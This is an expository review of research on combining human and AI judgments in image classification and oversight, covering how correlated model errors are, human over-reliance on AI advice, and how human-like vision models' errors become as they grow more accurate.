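In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists saw the program's risk ratings and then made the final decision. A hospital could instead have the radiologist and the program judge each mammogram separately, then combine their answers with a formula. In tests on photographs, such formulas have usually done better than either the person or the machine alone. People who see a machine's advice before deciding usually do better than they would alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone.

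### Letting a formula decide

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, tested a simple formula. The person names a category, and the machine gives a probability for every category, corrected for overconfidence. If the person answers $i$, the formula gives category $j$ the probability

$$P(j) = \frac{\varphi_{ij}\, m_j}{\sum_k \varphi_{ik}\, m_k},$$

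where $m_j$ is the machine's probability for category $j$ and $\varphi_{ij}$ is the share of pictures from category $j$ that people call $i$.

Suppose the machine assigns 70% to "bear" and 30% to "dog", and the person says "dog". If people call 90% of dogs and 5% of bears "dog", the formula gives "dog" a score of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and "bear" a score of 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The combined answer is "dog", with 89% confidence. If the machine had assigned 98% to "bear", the combined answer would have been "bear", with 73% confidence.

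On noisy photographs from 16 categories, people were wrong 10.0% of the time and the network VGG-19 was wrong 11.1% of the time, but a formula that combined the two was wrong only 6.6% of the time. The formula worked well with as few as ten pictures with known answers.

That formula assumes that, within a category, the person's answer doesn't depend on the machine's probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, dropped this assumption and estimated how closely the two judges resemble each other. They took 1,200 ImageNet photographs and added four levels of noise to each, which gave 4,800 pictures. Each of 145 people labeled 200 of them and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five networks, each in four versions, labeled them too. (Guo, Wu and Yiu's data on 145 people and 20 models appear to come from the same collection,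 so their results are not independent evidence.)

In this model, each judge has a hidden score for every category, and the score tends to be higher for the correct one. A program uses pictures with known answers to estimate how well each judge's scores pick out the correct category and how strongly the two judges' scores rise and fall together. It then works out the most probable category for each new picture. The correlation between scores was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines.

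Much of the gain came from knowing how confident each judge was. The table shows the average accuracy of person-machine pairs when the program had different information besides the two labels:

| Extra information | Least noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Categories that each judge tends to confuse | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Person's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Machine's confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
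| All three | 93.3% | 74.8% |

Steyvers and colleagues also worked out when a person and a machine will do better than both two people and two machines. This is a harder test than beating each judge alone. Let $d_H$ and $d_M$ measure how clearly the person's and the machine's scores separate the correct category from the others, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their scores. If both judges' scores vary equally, the strength of the pair is

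$$r = \sqrt{\frac{d_H^2 + d_M^2 - 2\rho\, d_H d_M}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

The pair with the largest $r$ is the most accurate. For two equally good judges, the formula reduces to $d\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$, so a second judge adds less as the correlation $\rho$ rises.

The researchers used score correlations of 0.33 between a person and a machine, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two machines. At those values, a person who labels 80% of pictures correctly gains more from a machine than from another person if the machine is right at least 63% of the time. Once the machine's accuracy passes about 96%, pairing it with a second machine helps more than pairing it with the person. If the person's and machine's scores were uncorrelated, even a machine with 35% accuracy would help the person more than a second person would. A less accurate machine can therefore be useful, but in the experiments, adding the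 weakest network, AlexNet, to a person did not always beat adding another person.

### A weaker person or a stronger machine

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found that a weaker human partner could help a classifier more than a stronger machine could. They used three sets of labels that online workers had given to 10,000 small CIFAR-10 pictures, with 81.9% to 82.8% of the labels correct. Thirteen classifiers trained on the workers' labels for 40,000 other pictures were all more accurate than the workers, scoring between 84.5% and 90.0%.

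The classifiers' mistakes resembled one another more than they resembled people's. The researchers compared classifiers and people on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where two unrelated judges would match about 50% of the time. Two classifiers matched at least 59% of the time, even though the researchers had trained them on different workers' labels. A classifier and a person matched 46% to 49% of the time.

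Liu and colleagues then gave each classifier a partner. A perfect chooser picked the right answer whenever either had it. A more realistic rule used the partner's answer only when the classifier's confidence was low. These are the results for a classifier that scored 85.0% alone:

| Partner | Partner's accuracy | Perfect chooser | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 81.9% | 95.8% | 90.1% |
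| Best other machine | Up to 90.0% | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Majority vote of three people | 91.0% | 97.1% | 93.2% |

Based on the perfect chooser's results, the classifier's errors have a correlation of about 0.11 with the person's errors and 0.57 with the stronger machine's. With one person as the partner, the confidence rule achieved 35% to 47% of the possible gain, depending on the classifier.

Replacing the weaker classifier with the best one would give 90.0% accuracy, about the same as adding a person to the weaker one, with much less work. A better argument for adding a person is that it also helped the best classifier, raising its accuracy to 92.7%, while adding another machine raised it only to 91.1%.

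Some of the low error correlation may also come from the workers' carelessness. They mislabeled about 18% of the pictures, while people in the data that Kerrigan and colleagues used mislabeled only 4.6% of similar CIFAR-10 pictures. A worker who clicks too quickly can mislabel even pictures that are easy for both people and machines. Such mistakes lower the error correlation but do not show that people and machines perceive the pictures differently.

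### Using one model to check another

If machines tend to make the same mistakes, a machine that checks another's work will often approve its errors. Most of the evidence comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the key for grading others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

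*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found a similar bias in models that graded written answers without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model approved 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% correct compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

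Using several models as judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth from the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine models, which were all wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole test.

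Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, which raised the panel's value to that of 3.8 independent judges. On the first set of questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a set of safety questions, where those three averaged 71%, the mixed panel scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the three. Diversity seems to help most when the best judges are not much better than the rest.

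Asking the same model again is a particularly weak check on visual tasks. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models three times each on following paths in 300 images. Error consistency between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, far higher than between recent models and people in *LAION-C*. When two runs of GPT-5.4 both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence of eight colors 47% of the time.

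A different model can be a better check on a model's answers than a second attempt by the same model. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, tested models on finding the right place to click in a screenshot. A second, cheaper model caught 61% of GPT-6.1's misses, while a second attempt by GPT-6.1 caught only 17%, though the cheaper model also flagged more answers for checking. On 600 tasks, GPT-6.1 missed 82 targets, even when it could zoom in before clicking. Voting over three of its own attempts reduced the misses to 76, and voting among three different models reduced them to 74. When a model instead scored and compared the three models' suggestions, the misses fell to 56. The other models had often found the right target, but a simple vote gained little from their correct answers.

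### When a person sees the advice and decides

Most experiments on human-AI teams leave the final decision to the person. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

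Doing better than people alone is an easy test for a human-AI team. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a team can pass it if the person always follows a more accurate AI. In that case, involving the person does not improve accuracy.

The main difference between successful and unsuccessful teams was whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. Where people were more accurate, the team beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was more accurate, the team did an average of 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that found both results. With bird photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time and the team 69%.

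Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The accuracy gap may also explain part of the pattern, because a person who is much less accurate than the AI has far fewer chances to correct it than to overrule it wrongly.

The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better partner when they chose among fixed options, as in image classification. They did slightly better when they created something, such as a text or picture, but this gain could not be distinguished from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. In the three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, teams did 0.22 better than the better partner, but three experiments are too few to establish a benefit.

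### Lung scans and shared mistakes

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, studied how medical trainees with little experience of reading scans used an AI system to diagnose lung cancer. In their first experiment, 336 trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital judged whether growths on 30 CT scans were benign or malignant. The AI system was right on 25 of the 30 scans. Some trainees saw its assessments during a 25-minute training workshop, some during the test, some during both and some not at all. The researchers also calculated how accurate groups of three would be if they decided by majority vote:

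| AI assistance | Average trainee | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| Test only | 75.5% | 82.6% |
| Training and test | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| AI alone | 83.3% | – |

The average trainee did worse than the AI alone in every group. Trainees who had the AI only during the test rejected 67% of its wrong diagnoses, so they got about 3.3 more scans right than if they had always followed it. But they also rejected 23% of its correct diagnoses, which led them to get about 5.7 scans wrong. Training with the AI helped mainly by lowering this second rate to 16%. The AI was wrong on only five scans, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well trainees would recognize its mistakes in general.

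A vote among three trainees who had the AI in both phases beat the AI. Their individual diagnoses were already more accurate, and their errors overlapped relatively little. If trainees' errors had been independent, votes would have been 5.1 percentage points more accurate without AI assistance, but only 2.0 points more accurate with the AI in both phases. Advice from a single AI therefore does not necessarily make people's mistakes more alike, although having the AI only during training slightly increased the overlap.

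The trainees also seem to have learned from the AI. In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group had the AI for the first 15 scans and then worked without it. They were right on 87.7% of the remaining scans, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the AI. Working with a machine may therefore make people better at checking it, at least when they can still see the scan and have to make their own diagnosis.

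### Where the gain is lost

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi and colleagues tested both ways of forming a team on text questions about AI safety. Working separately, groups of three people had scored 62.5% and Sonnet had scored 65.3%. Always choosing the better of their two answers would have scored 78.0%.

People with AI assistance achieved almost none of that gain. One group saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with reasons for each, and scored 61.7%, lower than people alone or Sonnet alone. Another group worked with Gemini, which divided each question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. This group scored 64.5%, about one percentage point better than Gemini alone, although a perfect chooser could have gained 13 points.

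Over-reliance explains much of this loss. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time when working alone, but only 20.6% when they saw its suggestions. The drop with Gemini was similar, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Assistance made people more accurate on questions that the AI got right, but an overseer could have got those right by accepting its answer. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

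Combining the answers afterward did not recover the gain, because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in only 73% of comparisons. The figure was 68% for Gemini, and 64% for people when their level of agreement was used as the measure of confidence. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings, the teams averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the people and the AI, even when the best rule for each combination was chosen using the test results.

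The formulas for photographs used better information. When Liu and colleagues' classifiers were unsure, they were usually less accurate than people, so low confidence was a good reason to use a person's answer.

The lung-scan trainees lost more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, while the people judging AI safety accepted too many wrong answers. Both groups had trouble telling which advice to trust, and this seems to lose most of the potential gain. Telling people to be more skeptical of AI would therefore not solve the problem. Over-reliance makes it worse, though, because once a person has adopted the AI's answer, there is no disagreement left to examine, either with a formula or by asking a second person.

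Shi and colleagues suggest asking for the person's judgment before showing the AI's, which would preserve the disagreement. They also cite the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Neither method would help if cases were sent to a person based on the AI's confidence, because the person would never see the AI's most confident mistakes.

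## Do better vision models err more like people?

If vision models made more human-like errors as they improved, people could predict those errors more easily, but the models would be less useful as a second opinion. The evidence suggests that errors do become more human-like until models are about as accurate as people. Beyond that point, higher accuracy has not reliably made the errors more human-like.

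### Accuracy caught up before errors did

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues showed 90 people pictures from 17 test sets, which included sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added blur or noise. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people assigned it to one of 16 categories. The researchers compared the 85,120 answers with those of 52 models. The best models, most of which were trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the test sets. But the error consistency between these models and people was well below the error consistency between one person and another.

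People were more accurate than the models on five of the test sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures. On these sets, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people. On the other 12, the models were more accurate than people, and the most accurate models did not make more human-like errors than the rest.

The highest possible kappa falls as two observers' accuracies move further apart, which may explain part of this contrast. As a model improves, this maximum rises if the model is catching up with people and falls if it is pulling ahead. If people are right on 70% of pictures, a model that is right on 80% could reach a kappa of 0.74, but one that is right on 95% could reach only 0.22.

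Training also made a difference. Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million pictures, was much more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures paired with text, came close to people in both accuracy and error consistency. The researchers could not fully explain why. A ResNet-50 they trained on labels produced by CLIP handled distortions no better than an ordinary one.

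Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, got closer to human errors with models designed to draw pictures from written descriptions. To classify a picture, a model such as Google's Imagen adds random noise to it and then tries to restore it once for each category, using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". It chooses the category whose restored picture is closest to the original. These are some of the results on the same 17 test sets:

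| Model | Shape answers when shape and texture conflict | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| CLIP | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 with noise added in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Imagen's errors were more like people's than ViT-22B's were, although Imagen was less accurate. Imagen's preference for shape probably doesn't explain this by itself, because adding noise made ResNet-50 rely on shape far more often but made its errors slightly less like people's. Imagen was also much worse than people at recognizing rotated objects, and its errors still matched people's far less closely than people's errors match one another's.

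### Better at recognition, worse as models of vision?

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that the most accurate networks are becoming less like human and monkey vision. Some of their evidence comes from recordings of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognizing objects. Researchers tested how well networks' internal activity predicted these neurons' responses to pictures. Predictions improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in responses, but got worse at higher accuracies. In a second set of recordings, a 2023 network with higher accuracy than people was no better at predicting neurons' responses than a 2019 network.

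They also compared the parts of a picture that most influenced each network's answer with the parts that people had marked as important. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people most closely. More accurate networks matched people much less closely and often relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

The trend lines in this work follow only the networks that best match people at each level of accuracy, which can exaggerate a decline. Some network has to match people best, so every network more accurate than that one will match them less well, even if accuracy makes no difference.

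*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models were less human-like. Vision transformers are networks that divide a picture into patches and combine information from all of them. The researchers distorted 25 pictures in 24 ways, at five strengths each, and compared people's ratings of how good the results looked with how much each distortion changed a model's internal representation. Larger models matched the ratings less well, as did models that had seen each training picture more often. Training on ten times as many different pictures made little difference.

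Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, reached a more favorable result with over 600 models and eight collections of brain recordings from monkeys and people. In all 84 brain regions and sensor groups, more accurate models predicted the responses better. For models trained on ImageNet, the correlations between accuracy and prediction quality ranged from 0.38 to 0.93. Among those with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation was still 0.67 when prediction quality was averaged across all eight collections. Predictions improved less at higher accuracy, but they did not get worse.

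Two of the three researchers had earlier worked on *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), which found that as models and their training sets grew, the models' behavior kept becoming more human-like, but their predictions of brain activity stopped improving. The models designed for that study had learned from at most 1.4 million pictures, so many of them had probably not yet reached human performance.

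### How different measures give different answers

The studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Researchers usually predict brain responses by fitting a weighted sum of a model's features to the responses to one set of pictures, then testing it on another set. Suppose a network detects both an animal's shape and the compression traces in the image file, while the brain region responds only to shape. The fitted sum can give the traces a weight of zero and predict the region's responses well, even if the network relies on the traces for its own answers.

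Good predictions of brain activity therefore show that a network contains information the brain also uses, but not that the network uses it to classify pictures. A larger network may contain more of this information and also more information about cues people ignore. It could then predict brain activity better while relying more on those cues for its decisions. Comparing which picture regions influence people and networks is a more direct test of what affects their answers. Gokce and colleagues also used measures that need no fitted sum, and these showed the same upward trend, but less clearly.

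Ratings of distorted pictures measure something different from categorization errors. Someone who sees a photograph of a dog covered in fine noise will notice the noise and still recognize the dog. A classifier doesn't need to represent the noise to answer "dog", and ignoring it should make the classifier more accurate but a worse match for people's ratings. The results of Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fit this explanation, since models whose training included heavily altered pictures also matched the ratings less well. Their study therefore doesn't show that larger models make errors that are less human-like.

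The remaining disagreement is about neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, where both sides used fitted predictions. Linsley and colleagues put the turning point at about 70% accuracy, but the more accurate group of models that Gokce and colleagues analyzed started at 40%. A strong rise between 40% and 70% could therefore hide a small decline above 70%. A steep decline seems unlikely, because 12 additional models, some trained on as many as 2.2 billion pictures, followed the same leveling trend.

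### Distortions on a scale of human difficulty

Behavioral studies compare the answers themselves, which is closer to what an overseer needs to know. Xu and colleagues re-analyzed the human answers from 14 of the 2021 test sets, along with those of 31 models. Earlier comparisons had often averaged over light and heavy distortions, or equated a level of blur with a level of noise without checking that people found them equally hard.

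They instead graded each distortion by how much it lowered human accuracy. They converted each accuracy $a$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_u$ are people's average log-odds on distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. With $\bar{l}_u = 2.14$ (an accuracy of about 89%) and $s_u = 0.28$, a distortion that lowered everyone's accuracy to 80% would score (1.39 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −2.7. It would get this score whether it was blur, noise or low contrast.

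The distortions fell into four groups, from those that barely affected people to those that reduced them to guessing. Xu and colleagues left out the last group because people who are guessing make errors that have little in common. For the mild and severe groups, they averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement (how often two observers choose the same wrong label) and divided the result by the same average measured between people.

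Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures, but under mild distortion their errors were less human-like than those of convolutional networks and models trained on pictures with text, such as CLIP. Under severe distortion, vision transformers and the models trained with text were about equally human-like, and convolutional networks were the least so. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and vision transformers, but its abstract and detailed results support the order given here.

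For convolutional networks, error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur or noise. An overseer could therefore learn in light haze that such a network struggles with the same pictures as people, and be badly misled by expecting the same in thick fog.

Overall, none of the 31 models agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another, although several came close on misclassification agreement under mild distortion. The study had only four participants for each distortion level and tested mostly older model designs. It also didn't establish whether the differences came from the networks' design or their training data.

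### Silhouettes and four models that reached the ceiling

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested newer systems. Their 45 models included 23 commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One task was to name the object in each of 80 black silhouettes, choosing from 16 categories. Ten people who had judged the same silhouettes for an earlier study were right 71.9% of the time, and their average error consistency with one another was 0.489.

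Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than people. Only four of these reached the human-human ceiling: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4-Pro (0.493). The median for the other 30 was 78% of the ceiling.

The title *More Accurate, Less Human* overstates the result, because accuracy and error consistency were weakly positively correlated across all the models (0.38). Grouping the models by accuracy shows where that correlation comes from:

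| Accuracy on silhouettes | Models | Average error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Below people's 71.9% | 11 | 0.28 |
| 71.9% to 80% | 19 | 0.41 |
| Above 80% | 15 | 0.40 |

More accurate models made more human-like errors until they were as accurate as people, but further gains in accuracy didn't make their errors more human-like. Kappa, the measure of agreement, has a lower maximum when two observers differ in accuracy, but that doesn't fully explain the result. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 84% of the time and had a kappa of 0.37, while a model with that accuracy could reach about 0.66 with a person who is right 72% of the time.

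Models with similar accuracy could differ widely in how closely their errors matched people's. CLIP had twice the error consistency of a vision transformer trained only on labeled pictures (0.45 versus 0.22), although the two networks had similar designs and were both right about 75% of the time. Newer versions of a model were not consistently more human-like. Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 0.43 in version 4.5, 0.59 in 4.6, 0.33 in 4.7 and 0.39 in 4.8.

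These differences could matter to an overseer. From the reported accuracies and kappas, it is possible to work out roughly how often each model fails on silhouettes that a randomly chosen person gets wrong or right:

| Second observer | Fails when the person is wrong | Fails when the person is right | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 63% | 14% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 7% | 18% |
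| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 10% | 11% |

A person's difficulty with a silhouette predicts version 4.6's errors much better than version 4.7's. But version 4.7 is more useful as a second opinion, because it and the person misjudge the same silhouette less often. If a company updated from 4.6 to 4.7, its overseers would be less able to predict where the software would make errors, even though the new version was slightly more accurate.

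The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 80 silhouettes. Klein and colleagues' margin was about 0.2 for 400 pictures. With 80, it would be more than twice as wide for a single pair of observers, although comparing a model with ten people probably narrows it. Some of the four top models may also have scored so high partly by luck, since they were the best of 45. The ceiling is an average, and scores for pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The results are good evidence that current models' errors can resemble people's about as closely as people's errors resemble each other's, but weak evidence about which models' errors are the most human-like.

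Models that did well on silhouettes did not necessarily resemble people on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also asked models which of three colors or three objects was the odd one out, and how many colors a chart contained. Correlations between the models' rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest on silhouettes, matched people's choice of the odd object only 40% of the time, and a model could get 39% by always choosing the same position. The much smaller GPT-5-Nano had one of the lower silhouette scores among the commercial models (0.29) but matched people's choice of the odd object 55% of the time.

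The type of training also seemed to matter here. Among the models that don't answer in words, the one that best matched people's color judgments had learned from pictures without labels. Those that had learned from pictures with text best matched people's choices of the odd object.

### Shared concepts or matching answers

These results count against the idea that capable learners will automatically make the same errors as people. They are weaker evidence about the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that such learners will share human concepts. A model could share people's concept of a dog but make different errors because it applies the concept better, for example by recognizing dogs in silhouettes that people can't make out.

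Human-like errors don't prove that a model shares human concepts either, as Athreya and Malladi acknowledge. If a bear's silhouette looks like a dog's, any observer without further information is likely to answer "dog", whatever cues they use. Claude Opus 4.6 gave people's most common answer on 65 of the 80 silhouettes but the correct answer on only 62, so at least three of the answers it shared with people were wrong. Giving the same wrong answers is a closer match than failing on the same pictures, but misleading silhouettes could also produce it.

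The results for convolutional networks show that a network's errors can match people's even when it relies on different cues. Xu and colleagues suggest that texture and shape usually go together in a lightly distorted picture, so a network that relies on texture can fail on many of the same pictures as a person who relies on shape. Severe distortion can destroy the texture while leaving some of the shape, and the errors then no longer match.

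A model that shared people's concepts should keep answering like them when the distortion or the task changes. The weak agreement across Athreya and Malladi's tasks is therefore some evidence against broadly shared concepts. But it is not decisive, because two people can share the concepts of a dog, a wolf and a cat and still disagree about which is the odd one out.

Brain recordings can provide a stricter test than fitted predictions alone. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 models with the brain activity of ten people who watched more than 1,000 short videos. Very different models scored about equally well on the usual measures. With fitted predictions, the best models matched a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's did, so this test could no longer show what the models lacked.

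The researchers then tested how each model related to the rest of the visual system. A given brain region resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern is very similar from person to person. If part of a model works like that region, it should resemble the other regions to the same degrees. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models with nearly equal scores on the usual measures could differ sharply on it. Höfling and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may be good enough for choosing a model that predicts brain activity, but that claims that a model and the brain perform similar computations need stronger evidence.

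An overseer can use the overlap between a model's errors and people's without knowing whether their concepts match. If tests show that a model fails mostly where people do, its users have good reason to check the cases they find hard, as long as the pictures resemble those in the test. But they would need to retest the model after an update or a move to worse conditions, because in these studies the overlap changed greatly with new versions and heavier distortion.
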